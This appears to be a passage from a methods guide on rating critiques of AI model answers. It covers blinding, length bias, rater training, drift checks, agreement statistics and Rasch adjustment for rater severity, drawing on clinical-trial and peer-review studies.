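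People may take more care when they know they will be assessed, which researchers call a Hawthorne effect. The school in Geneva recorded sessions for a whole academic year and the team sampled from them later, so supervisors had time to get used to the recorder and couldn't tell which sessions would be rated. If everyone in a study takes equal extra care, the scores will be too high but the comparison between groups may still be fair. A study of training is more vulnerable to bias, because trained providers know which behaviours to perform for the recording. Rating critiques that they wrote in their ordinary work, without expecting a rating, would be a useful check.

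### How much difference blinding makes

The best evidence on observer bias comes from clinical trials, where assessors judge patients rather than feedback. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) found usable data from 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, they calculated an odds ratio from each set of assessors. This ratio is the odds of treatment failure in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a figure below 1 favours the treatment. They then divided the unblinded ratio by the blinded one.

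The pooled result was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. If blinded assessors put a treatment's odds ratio at 0.50, unblinded assessors would on average put it at 0.32, making the treatment look considerably better. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures among treated patients and 18% fewer among controls. The bias varied widely between trials and sometimes made the treatment look worse.

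Good agreement between assessors did not prevent this bias. In the 12 trials with suitable data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Changing the verdict on a median of only 3% of patients would have removed the difference between the blinded and unblinded estimates of the effect. A few generous decisions, mostly in one group, can distort a comparison even when assessors agree on most patients.

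*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* lists the results of similar comparisons that Hróbjartsson's group made for other outcomes. On rating scales, the closest equivalent to scoring feedback, unblinded assessors overstated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40). For time to an event such as a relapse, the ratio of unblinded to blinded estimates was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93). In the more recent *Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues extended the work to 66 trials with 9,451 patients. The pooled ratio of odds ratios was 0.71, an average exaggeration of 29%.

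Other studies found no effect. When researchers compared trials that had blinded assessors with trials that did not, the pooled ratio was 1.01, although this analysis mixed subjective and objective outcomes. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* made a similar comparison across 858 drug trials and found ratios of 1.00 for harms overall and 1.01 for subjective harms. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the evidence from comparisons between trials as low in certainty and from comparisons within trials as moderate. Comparisons within a trial are more convincing because blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients, whereas separate trials differ in much besides blinding. However, trials that use both kinds of assessor may not be typical.

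The amount of bias in ratings of critiques can't be predicted from these numbers. But someone who scores graduates of a training course they designed has the same sort of stake in the result as a doctor who hopes a new treatment works, and rating critiques takes at least as much personal judgement as assessing wounds. Blinding is also easy when the material is text.

### What to hide and what to show

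| Fact to hide | How raters could find out | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the feedback | Names, account numbers, remarks such as "as a nurse, I would..." | Use random codes and remove personal remarks, unless the argument depends on them |
| Whether the provider had training | Headings or jargon from the course | Put every critique into the same layout |
| Whether the feedback came before or after training | Dates, file numbers, recent events in the task | Remove dates and balance the tasks across both periods |
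| Whether a person or an AI system wrote it | Formatting, stock phrases, a lack of typing errors | Use one layout and correct spelling throughout, if no item concerns language |
| What happened next | The revised answer, the agreed verdict, other raters' scores | Withhold these until the rater has finished |

Half of the providers should critique answer set A before training and set B afterwards, while the other half do the reverse. If every provider critiqued the sets in the same order, raters would soon learn which answers belong to which period, and the second set might also be easier.

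Raters should then receive critiques from all conditions in a random order that differs for each rater. Raters may become stricter as they tire or more lenient as they get used to poor work. If they score all the early critiques first, any such drift will look like an effect of training.

Denison, Bate and Thompson (2016), in *Tablet versus paper marking in assessment*, compared comments that medical examiners in Aberdeen wrote by hand in 2012 with comments that examiners typed on iPads in 2013. The team removed the students' details and transcribed all the comments, and two observers who had taken no part in the examinations analysed them. The stated reason for transcribing was convenience, but it also removed the handwriting, which would have shown the observers which comments were written on paper. The typed comments scored slightly higher for quality, 2.41 against 2.18 on a five-point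 scale, even though they were shorter on average.

Whoever prepares the material can also bias it. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* describes a blinded committee that reads a case summary to decide whether a patient has suffered harm. If the summary's writer knew the patient's treatment, they may have emphasised or downplayed some details, and blinding the committee won't correct that. A transcriber who knows which providers had training could likewise tidy those providers' sentences or choose more flattering clips of them. Transcribers and editors should work from coded files and apply the same written rules to every record.

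Raters need to see the task, the full answer that the provider criticised, both sides of any conversation, and the expert's list of faults if the rubric refers to one. They don't need the name of the model that wrote the answer, which could affect how many faults they expect. Where possible, they should only rate critiques of answers they haven't judged themselves, so that they aren't defending an earlier verdict.

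Published accounts often omit how raters were kept blind. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found 18 trials that relied on assessors' ratings. All 18 reported that the assessors were blind, but five didn't describe how they maintained the blinding.

### Checking whether the blinding worked

Removing labels may not be enough to blind the raters. Hróbjartsson and colleagues had to exclude trials in which supposedly blinded assessors could identify the treatment because ceramic material from the operation was visible on the X-ray. Critiques can also reveal who was trained. If a course teaches people to begin with "The main fault is", a rater who sees this phrase in half of the critiques will soon guess that their writers took the course. Length can also give this away if training makes people write more.

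The simplest test is to ask raters which condition they think each critique came from, and to allow "don't know" as a response. For each condition, the team can calculate:

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all responses

If a rater sees 100 critiques from trained providers, guesses 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and answers "don't know" for the other 20, the index is 0.4. Chance would produce 0, and 1 means that every guess was right. The team should also calculate the index for the untrained group, because a rater who always answers "trained" would score 1 for the trained group and −1 for the untrained group without being able to tell them apart.

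The index can be high even when the blinding hasn't failed, because if training improves critiques, raters who assume that the good ones came from trained providers will often be right. The team should ask raters to explain each guess. A reason such as "it uses the course headings" points to a leak, but "it found the error" may only show that the course worked. The team can also check whether raters still guess correctly among critiques with the same score.

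Raters should guess the conditions only after they have finished scoring, because being asked to guess makes them look for clues. By then it's too late to remove those clues, so a pilot beforehand with a few other people is worthwhile. They can read a sample, guess the conditions and mark the words that revealed them.

### Bias from features that raters can see

Raters who can't tell who wrote a critique can still respond to features that have little to do with quality. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) studied this at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. They asked authors, reviewers and meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewing of several papers) to rate the reviews of submitted papers. Some reviewers and meta-reviewers rated reviews of papers they had not handled. The study collected 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews from 7,740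 people. Evaluators could see both the paper and the review, and scored the review's overall quality from 1 to 7, with a description for each point. They also used five-point scales to rate how well the reviewer understood the paper and the review's coverage, substantiation and constructiveness.

For a randomised experiment on length, the team made a padded copy of each of ten reviews. They turned headings into opening sentences, repeated the summary in other sections, pasted in the paper's abstract and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice ratings as prose. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words. The team then randomly assigned 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers, none of whom had seen the original reviews, to score either the original or the padded version of one review. The participants knew they were in a study of review quality but not that it concerned length.

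The original reviews averaged 3.73 out of 7 and the padded ones 4.29. If one person scored the original and another the padded copy, the padded copy had a 64% chance of getting the higher score, counting ties as half. The 334 reviewers gave padded copies an extra 0.58 points and the 124 meta-reviewers an extra 0.39, so even people with experience overseeing reviews favoured the padded copies.

Padding raised the scores on all four criteria, by 0.25 for understanding, 0.31 for substantiation, 0.37 for constructiveness and 0.83 for coverage. Coverage may have risen more partly because of how the item was worded. Raters judged whether the review comments adequately on the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and the padding included sentences that restated the reviewer's ratings of such qualities. A rater who only looked for a sentence on each would have found more of them in the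 padded copy. Such an item is classed as "hackable" in the RIFT taxonomy.

In the observational part of the study, Goldberg and colleagues found that authors gave an average score of 3.24 to reviews recommending rejection of their own papers and 4.65 to reviews recommending acceptance. Reviews that recommend acceptance could be better, so the team compared 418 matched pairs. Both reviews in a pair were of the same paper, and the same author had rated both. The longer review was at most 1.5 times the length of the shorter, and the two reviews' average scores from people other than the authors were within one point of each other.

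Matching can't rule out every other explanation, since authors know their papers best and may notice mistakes in a hostile review that outsiders miss. But a gap of 1.41 points is large, and the other groups' scores showed no strong trend with the recommendation. Anyone who wrote an answer or critique is therefore a poor choice to rate criticism of it.

The evaluators were also inconsistent. When two evaluators compared the same pair of reviews and each had a preference, they disagreed in 28% to 32% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They also differed in how harshly they rated, with the largest differences among authors. The study was limited because participants volunteered and their ratings had no consequences for anyone. With rewards at stake, raters might take more care, and reviewers would have a reason to pad their reviews.

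The raters in this study judged scientific reviews, but written critiques of model answers also vary in length and verdict, and blinding can't hide either. If trained providers write longer critiques than untrained ones, part of any difference in their scores may be due to length. The same doubt applies to trials of AI assistance for reviewers, such as the one at the ICLR 2025 conference, if the assistance makes reviews longer.

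One remedy is to compare critiques of similar length, for example by requiring that neither be more than 1.5 times as long as the other, the limit used in the NeurIPS study. This works best when length is unrelated to quality. If trained providers write more because they find more errors, matching by length will discard some of the real improvement.

Padded controls help the team estimate how much length alone affects ratings. The team takes some critiques from untrained providers, lengthens them with repetition until they match the trained group's average length, and mixes them in with the rest. No rater should see both versions of the same critique. If trained providers score 0.9 points higher than untrained ones and padding alone adds 0.4, length could account for nearly half of the difference. The remaining 0.5 is a rough estimate, because raters may not react to filler as they do to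 ordinary wordiness. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably correct for bias from unblinded participants or staff, and subtracting an estimate of length bias calls for similar caution.

If trained providers judge more answers unfavourably than untrained providers do, the team should compare scores separately for favourable and unfavourable critiques, because raters may prefer one kind regardless of quality.

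## Training raters to use the rubric alike

Raters apply their own standards even when a rubric is well written. According to *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on observing clinical skills, supervisors who watch the same consultation rate it differently whatever form they use. They notice different things and judge by criteria drawn from their own training and recent experience. Rater training can reduce these differences but not remove them.

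### Choosing the raters

Some items in a rubric for critiques require subject knowledge. Suppose someone in England asks how much notice an employer must give after five years' service, and a chatbot answers "Two weeks." One critic writes: "Section 86 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 requires a week for each year, so the answer is five weeks." Another writes: "Section 52 of the Employment Rights Act 1996 requires ten weeks." A rater can see that both critiques are specific without knowing any law. But the second is wrong, since section 52 is about time off to look for work, and a rater who doesn't know the law or look it up might give both critiques full marks for evidence and correction.

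Of the rubric's five items, "states its importance" is the safest for a lay rater to score, because its anchors only require checking whether the critic names a consequence. The expert's list of faults helps lay raters score the other items, but it can't cover every false claim or bad correction. If experts are scarce, they can score only the items that lay raters can't.

In *The effect of written standardized feedback on the structure and quality of surgical lectures*, Sterz, Höfer and colleagues (2016) compared lecture ratings by four surgeons and three medical students, who used a 22-item anchored scale and had two hours of training before each lecture series. The team concluded that expertise made no difference to the ratings, but also reported a correlation of 0.19 between expertise and overall rating (p = 0.002), which suggests a small difference. Many of the items, such as whether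 the lecturer stated the goal of the talk, require no surgical knowledge, so the study gives little evidence of whether the students could tell a true criticism from a false one.

Experts can also be harder to train. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues note in their 2026 review, *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, that training may have less influence on experienced workplace assessors, especially when the reference scores conflict with the assessors' own idea of competence.

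### Frame-of-reference training

The aim of frame-of-reference training is for raters to share an idea of what each score looks like. For critiques of model answers, a session could go like this:

1. The trainer explains each item, reads out the anchors and shows a critique that earns each score.
2. Raters score several shared critiques alone. Thampy and colleagues describe an interview study in which examiners engaged less with a practice video if they already knew the expert panel's score.
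3. The trainer reveals the agreed scores and the reasons for them. Raters compare these with their own scores and start with the largest gaps, as teachers did in *When less is more* when they were learning to rate teamwork.
4. For each gap, raters point to the words in the critique that led to their score. "It seemed thorough" gives the group nothing to discuss, but "I counted the name of the Act as a source" does.
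5. Raters score new critiques alone. Better scores on the old ones might only show that they remember the answers.

The examples should include middling critiques as well as obviously good and bad ones, because raters find the middling ones harder to place.

In *Does the Medium Matter?*, five teachers followed a similar cycle before rating medical students' reflective writing. They scored two samples alone, met to compare interpretations, and asked the rubric's original authors to clarify some definitions. They then scored two batches of ten, discussing the scores and amending a shared guide after each batch. Training ended when reliability reached 0.80. A group can reach that threshold by luck on batches this small, so requiring a pass on one more batch would be safer.

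Another approach is to warn raters about common errors, such as leniency or the halo effect. But raters can comply without reading any more carefully, which replaces one bias with another. If a critique deserves 2 on all five items, a rater worried about the halo effect may lower two of the scores just to make them vary. A rater warned about leniency may take a point off every score.

*Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) describes a trial of error training in which eight surgeons rated a video of knot-tying. Agreement was 0.71 in the trained group and 0.80 in the untrained group. The difference means little with so few raters, but the trained surgeons wrote more specific comments.

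### What the meta-analyses and trials found

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) reviews early research on four kinds of training. Two are frame-of-reference training and error training. The others are performance dimension training, which explains what each item covers, and behavioural observation training, which teaches raters to record what they see before judging it. Vergis and colleagues, summarising the results from 29 studies, report that all four kinds were moderately effective, but at different things. Error training reduced halo or leniency, while frame-of-reference training did most to improve accuracy, meaning closeness to reference scores.

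*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with over four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. The benefit was greatest for behavioural accuracy, which concerns whether raters noticed and remembered what happened, and for Borman's differential accuracy, which is based on the correlation between a rater's scores and the reference scores. A rater who scores everyone one point too low still has a perfect correlation, so a gain on this measure doesn't show that training has stopped raters from scoring too harshly.

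Results in medical education are weaker. Vergis and colleagues found 14 studies with a comparison group, ten of them randomised. Rater training showed no effect in any of the four studies on technical skills, or in six of the ten on other skills. Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, one of the trials that showed no effect, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them rate trainees' suturing and knot-tying. Many of the 14 studies were small enough to miss a real effect.

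*Effect of Rater Training on Reliability and Accuracy of Mini-CEX Scores* (Cook, Dupras and colleagues, 2008) tested a workshop that combined all four kinds of training. The mini-CEX is a form for rating a junior doctor's consultation with a patient. The researchers randomly assigned 31 clinical teachers to attend the workshop immediately or later, and both groups rated videos at the start and four weeks later. Reliability rose from 0.40 to 0.43 in the workshop group and from 0.43 to 0.53 in the group still waiting, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Accuracy didn't improve either.

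Cook and colleagues also compared ratings of live consultations from the year before the workshop and the year after, including another 21 people who attended. Reliability rose from 0.18 to 0.34, but the raters' typical error stayed about the same. Reliability can rise even if the raters don't improve, when the doctors they observe differ more from one another, and that may have happened here.

A longer course did better. In 2004, Holmboe and colleagues gave doctors four days of training. Vergis and colleagues report that agreement improved and was still better eight months later, and they consider this the only high-quality study of the 14.

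In *Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy*, Watari, Ohtsuka and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 36 physical therapists to two 90-minute online training sessions or to studying the rubric on their own. The therapists rated videos of someone playing a student testing a patient's hip muscles. The table gives their agreement with the correct scores, where 1 is perfect.

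| Group | Before | After | One month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trained raters | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| All untrained raters | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Trained, below 0.60 at the start | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Untrained, below 0.60 at the start | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Trained, 0.60 or above at the start | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Untrained, 0.60 or above at the start | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The two groups' changes over time did not differ significantly across all 36 raters (p = 0.16), but they did among raters who started below 0.60 (p = 0.02). Good raters stayed about where they were. The one-month result is less convincing than it looks, because the trained group had discussed two of the three test videos during the course.

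Thampy and colleagues found similarly mixed results in 20 studies of examiners in simulated clinical examinations. The largest trial they describe, by Yeates and colleagues, involved 171 examiners at 12 medical schools. The training group spent 35 minutes scoring two benchmark videos, comparing their scores with an expert panel's and discussing them. Training did not improve accuracy overall, but it did for borderline performances, and it reduced the variability of outlying examiners. In several other studies, the trained examiners were harsher. In one of these, a 90-minute workshop made physicians stricter but not measurably more accurate.

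All these studies measured how people rate performance. *Can Rater Training Improve the Quality and Accuracy of Workplace-Based Assessment* (Kogan, Dine and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring feedback, because it assessed the comments raters wrote. It randomly assigned 94 physicians to a control group or to in-person training followed by online exercises, and 77 finished. Each physician assessed ten scripted videos of junior doctors with patients, before and after the training. The trained group's comments scored higher for specificity (2.76 against 2.31) and accuracy (2.37 against 2.06). Trained physicians also judged correctly how much supervision the junior doctor needed in 58.1% of cases, against 49.7% for controls.

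The trained physicians made more correct observations per video, but also more incorrect ones. The abstract appears to mislabel the counts, since its figures add up only if the totals are 6.14 for the trained group and 4.33 for controls. On that reading, the trained group made 3.53 observations of one kind and 2.61 of the other, compared with 2.41 and 1.92 for controls. Kogan and colleagues also found that inappropriate strictness offset some of the benefit of training.

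Training may make raters score more harshly, so a team rating critiques has reason to finish it before the real scoring begins. If raters are trained halfway through, their stricter scores could make the critiques look worse than earlier ones. Testing candidates before hiring them also seems worthwhile, because physicians' accuracy at the start of Kogan and colleagues' trial predicted their accuracy at the end.

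### A calibration case

Suppose raters P and Q are practising with the five-item rubric. They read a third critique of the answer about notice periods: "The notice period is wrong. See the Employment Rights Act 1996." For "gives evidence", P awards 2 because the Act fits the anchor, "a fact, source or calculation that a reader can check". Q awards 1 because the Act has more than 200 sections and the critic doesn't say which one matters.

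Both have read the anchor reasonably, so telling one of them to be stricter or more generous won't help. The trainer asks what a person revising the answer would need, and they agree that the reviser shouldn't have to search a whole Act. The trainer then rewrites two of the anchors:

| Score | Old anchor | New anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives a reason too general to check | Gives a reason too general to check, or names a source without saying what it states or where to look |
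| 2 | Gives a fact, source or calculation that a reader can check and that supports the claim | Gives a checkable fact or calculation, or names a source and says what it states or where to look; the evidence supports the claim |

P and Q now score a fresh case alone. A chatbot has said that Laertes kills Polonius in *Hamlet*, and the critique reads: "Wrong killer. Read the play." Both award 1, which matches the reference score. To check whether they have just become stricter, the trainer adds a second critique: "Wrong killer. Hamlet stabs him through a curtain in Act 3, Scene 4." Both award 2. The trainer should still try the new wording on more critiques, then finalise it before the real scoring starts. If an anchor changes later, raters must rescore that item on everything they have already rated.

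### Checking for drift

Raters who agree at the end of training may not agree two months later. A team can detect this drift by mixing two kinds of check into the ordinary work, under new codes so that raters don't recognise them.

Repeated items are critiques that the rater has scored before. They should be unmemorable, and several weeks should pass before the rater scores them again. Small changes in both directions are normal, but changes mostly in one direction suggest drift. Suppose a rater rescores 20 critiques and gives 15 a lower total, 3 a higher one and 2 the same. Chance alone would produce such a lopsided result less than once in a hundred times.

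Pre-scored items are critiques with reference scores that the raters have never seen. They can reveal a problem that comparing raters with one another would miss. In this invented example, the first two rows show how far each rater's average total, out of 10, is from the reference.

| | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 5–6 | Weeks 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater P | +0.1 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Rater Q | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
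| Difference between P and Q | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

P and Q agree more closely by the end, but both have become a point too harsh. The team should also check each item separately, because a rater who has become too generous about evidence and too harsh about corrections can still have a perfect average.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, looked for rater effects in an OpenAI data set in which 15 people scored mostly model-written summaries of news articles. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept largely to the middle of the scale. The analysis compares raters with one another, not over time. They scored summaries rather than critiques, but the same patterns could appear in ratings of critiques.

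Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 5% of raters on each measure for possible retraining. This rule flags some raters even when everyone is rating well. A fixed limit, such as an average gap of half a point from the reference scores, avoids that. When a rater exceeds the limit, the team can retrain them and have someone rescore the work they have done since they last passed a check. It is uncertain whether retraining works, because none of the 20 studies that Thampy and colleagues reviewed tested refresher courses.

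### Agreement on the wrong standard

Training can also make raters agree on something false. If the trainer equates thoroughness with length, and the reference scores reflect this, a successful course will produce raters who all reward length, with excellent reliability. A rater who still disagrees after training may be the only one who has noticed the mistake. *Guidelines* makes a related point about clinical observers, whose personal emphases can be useful when they rest on good evidence.

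Better reference scores reduce this risk. Two or three experts who aren't running the course should score each practice critique separately and write down the words, anchor and source behind each score before they compare. They should settle factual disputes by checking the facts rather than voting. If they still disagree on a matter of judgement, the trainer can use the critique for discussion but not for testing.

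Some reference scores can come from the design of the material. For example, Mayo Clinic's *Effect of Faculty Development on Mini-CEX Score Reliability and Accuracy*, the registration for Cook and colleagues' trial, defines accuracy as agreement with the scripted level of performance in each video. A team rating critiques could plant an error in a sound answer, then write critiques that identify it, miss it or allege a different one. The design of each example would then largely determine the right scores for locating the fault and for false faults. The experts would still have to judge importance.

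Raters should also be free to disagree. The team can keep every score from before the discussion, let unconvinced raters record their reasons, and ask someone outside the course to review them. If several raters independently object to the same reference score, the experts should reconsider it. In the interview study that Thampy and colleagues describe, some examiners dismissed the panel's score when its justification didn't persuade them. This can be a sign of a weak justification as well as of stubbornness.

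None of this will expose a bias that the experts and raters share, such as the preference for padding in the NeurIPS experiment. To check for that preference, the team can give some experts a critique and others a padded copy. If the padded copy scores higher, the panel needs to correct its reference scores before using them to train anyone.

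## Measuring how reliable the ratings are

A team can check whether its rater training worked by having raters score the same critiques separately and comparing their scores. Several statistics measure agreement, and they can differ widely for the same set of scores. Even close agreement may not be enough for the team's decision. Two raters can give a critique the same score and still know little about its writer, who might do better or worse when critiquing the next answer.

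### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of critiques that two raters score identically. It is easy to understand, but raters who paid no attention would still match now and then. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if they gave each score as often as they actually did, but at random.

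Suppose raters P and Q sort 100 critiques into acceptable and unacceptable, then do the same with another 100.

| | Both accept | Both reject | Only P accepts | Only Q accepts | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| Sample 2 | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

In Sample 1, each rater accepts 90 of the 100 critiques. If they chose which ones to accept at random, they would both accept 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82%. That leaves 18 percentage points of possible agreement above chance. P and Q achieve 8 of them, and 8/18 is 0.44. In Sample 2, each rater accepts half the critiques, so they would agree on 50% by chance. P and Q achieve 40 of the remaining 50 points, which is 0.80.

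The lower kappa for Sample 1 is informative, although some statisticians complain that kappa is unfairly low when a sample is lopsided. In Sample 1, 15 critiques were rejected by at least one rater, but only 5 of those were rejected by both. In Sample 2, both raters rejected 45 out of 55. The ratings of Sample 1 would therefore be little help to a team that wants to find poor critiques. P and Q may not be bad raters, though, because the sample gave them few poor critiques to recognise. The team should include enough poor critiques in its reliability test and publish the four counts along with kappa.

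Ordinary kappa also treats every disagreement as equally serious. Weighted kappa takes account of its size, usually by squaring the gap between the two scores, so that a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap / average squared gap expected by chance)

Suppose P and Q score 90 critiques on one item of the rubric, and each gives thirty 0s, thirty 1s and thirty 2s. They match on 72 critiques, so ordinary kappa is 0.70. Weighted kappa compares the average squared gap between their scores with the gap expected by chance, which is 1.33 here. If all 18 disagreements are by one point, the actual average is 0.20 and weighted kappa is 0.85. If all 18 are by two points, the average is 0.80 and weighted kappa is 0.40.

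Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the amount expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and handles missing scores, whereas Cohen's kappa compares only two annotators. Fleiss' kappa works for larger groups, but researchers don't usually apply it to ordered scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) used alpha in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* for data with four ordered labels per item.

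The intraclass correlation estimates reliability from numerical scores, and its different versions can give very different results. Suppose rater P gives four critiques 1, 3, 5 and 7 out of 10, while rater Q gives them 4, 6, 8 and 10. The consistency version ignores the constant three-point gap and gives 1.0. The absolute-agreement version counts the gap as error and gives 0.60. Consistency is enough if both raters score every critique and the team only wants a ranking. If some critiques go to P and others to Q, or if there is a pass mark, the team needs absolute agreement. Separate versions also exist for one rater's scores and for the average of several raters, so a published figure means little without the name of its version.

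| Statistic | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Alongside another statistic, to show how often raters matched |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters and unordered categories, such as types of error |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters and ordered scores, such as 0, 1 and 2 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | More than two raters, or raters who each scored only some of the critiques |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical totals, such as the 0-to-10 score from the five-item rubric |

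### The decision determines the design

To work out how many critiques to collect from each provider, a team has to break down the variance in the scores by source, because none of these statistics gives that number. The figures below are invented. They are for totals on the five-item rubric after the team has removed differences in rater severity, and they assume no rater-by-provider interaction, meaning that no rater particularly likes one provider's style.

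| Source of variance | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | 1.0 | Some providers write better critiques on average than others |
| Critique within provider | 1.5 | Each provider writes some critiques better than others |
| Residual | 1.5 | Raters score the same critique differently, for reasons such as a lapse of attention |

The team can estimate these variances from pairs of scores. With the figures above, the squared difference between two raters' scores for the same critique would average 3.0, which is twice the residual variance. For two critiques by the same provider, the average would be 6.0, because it also includes twice the variance between critiques. For two critiques by different providers, it would be 8.0, because it also includes twice the provider variance.

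Suppose the team wants to rank providers, perhaps to decide whom to hire. The provider variance is then the real difference it is looking for, and everything else is error. If each provider writes *c* critiques and *r* raters score each one:

reliability = provider variance / (provider variance + critique variance/*c* + residual variance/(*c* × *r*))

| Ratings for each provider | Calculation | Reliability |
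|---|---|---|
| One rating of one critique | 1.0 / (1.0 + 1.5 + 1.5) | 0.25 |
| Ten raters on one critique | 1.0 / (1.0 + 1.5 + 0.15) | 0.38 |
| One rating on each of ten critiques | 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.15 + 0.15) | 0.77 |

Ten raters can judge the quality of one critique fairly precisely, but they can't tell from it whether its writer usually does as well. Even with unlimited raters, a ranking of writers based on one critique each would have a reliability of at most 0.40. Collecting one rating on each of ten critiques by the same writer takes raters the same time and is far more informative. With twelve critiques per writer, each rated once, reliability would reach 0.80.

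The calculation changes if the team wants to score individual critiques, for example to choose which ones to use for training a critique model. The team now wants to measure differences between critiques, whoever wrote them, so the critique variance is added to the numerator. With one rater, reliability is (1.0 + 1.5) / (1.0 + 1.5 + 1.5), or 0.63. Extra raters are worthwhile here, because using three reduces the residual variance to 0.5 and raises reliability to 0.83.

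Comparing group averages requires yet another design. Suppose a team can collect 200 ratings of critiques written by trained providers. The group's average is more precise if 200 providers write one critique each, with a standard error of about 0.14 points, than if 20 providers write ten each, with a standard error of about 0.25. But with one critique per provider, the reliability for ranking individuals is only 0.25, so the ratings would be a poor basis for dismissing anyone.

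A team has to decide how it will use the scores before it assigns raters. A paper that reports a single reliability figure should also state which decision the figure applies to and how many ratings it assumes. The variances used to calculate reliability depend on the people and tasks in the sample. If the feedback providers were equally skilled, the variance between them would be small, and the reliability of their ranking would be low however careful the raters were.

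### Adjusting for rater severity

Differences in severity between raters can make the ratings much less reliable. Suppose severity has a variance of 0.5, and one rater scores all ten of a provider's critiques, with a different rater for each provider. Reliability for ranking providers falls from 0.77 to 0.56, because some providers get a more lenient rater than others. If ten different raters each score one of a provider's ten critiques, reliability is 0.74 even without correcting for severity.

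Many-facet Rasch models can estimate severity and adjust for it. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use this version:

log(Pₙᵢⱼₖ / Pₙᵢⱼ₍ₖ₋₁₎) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ

Applied to critiques, Pₙᵢⱼₖ is the probability that rater *j* gives critique *n* a score of *k* on item *i*. The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the rater gives this score and not the one just below it. These odds depend on four things:

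- θₙ, the quality of the critique
- δᵢ, the difficulty of the item
- ρⱼ, the severity of the rater
- τⱼₖ, the rater's threshold for giving *k* instead of the score below

Suppose a critique has a quality of 1.0, the item has a difficulty of 0.2, and the threshold between scores of 1 and 2 is 0.3. For a rater of average severity (0), the log-odds of a 2 rather than a 1 are 1.0 − 0.2 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.5, so a 2 is about 1.65 times as likely as a 1. For a rater with a severity of 1.0, the log-odds are −0.5, so a 2 is about 0.61 times as likely as a 1. The critique is the same in both cases, so the model attributes the difference in expected scores to the rater.

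A rater's thresholds reveal habits that an average score can hide. An item scored from 0 to 2 has two thresholds, one for reaching 1 and one for reaching 2. A rater who gives almost everything a 1 has a low first threshold and a high second one, but may have an ordinary average. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure this habit by the spread of a rater's thresholds. The equation in their paper implies that a wide spread indicates a preference for the middle score, although one passage describes the relationship the other way round.

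The model needs overlapping assignments. Suppose P scores only critiques from one annotation agency and gives them an average of 7, while another rater, R, scores only critiques from a second agency and gives them an average of 5. The first agency may be better, or P may be more lenient, and we can't tell which from these scores. Now suppose both also score the same 20 critiques, and P's average is 6.5 while R's is 5.5. About one point of the two-point gap is then due to P being more lenient than R. The overlap can be indirect, for instance if P shares some critiques with Q and Q shares others with R. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give three to five ratings per item as an example of enough replication, but warn that replication doesn't help if separate groups of raters never score the same material.

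### The reanalysis of OpenAI's summary ratings

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to the scores that OpenAI's 15 raters gave to news summaries. The summaries came from 19 sources: language models, human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. Raters used four seven-point scales, and 371 of the summaries had scores from at least two people.

| Scale | Weighted kappa |
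|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.50 |
| Content coverage | 0.48 |
| Overall quality | 0.47 |
| Coherence | 0.31 |

For factual accuracy, raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time. As in Sample 1, the scores were skewed, with most raters giving many 7s and rarely using the lower end of the scale. The paper calls the low kappas an artefact of this skew. That is only partly reassuring, because the figures don't establish whether the raters could reliably recognise a poor summary.

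Among the models, T5 had the highest average raw score, followed by a model trained on human-written news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After the adjustment for raters, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than all the other models and the human writers. The paper concludes that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters scored them.

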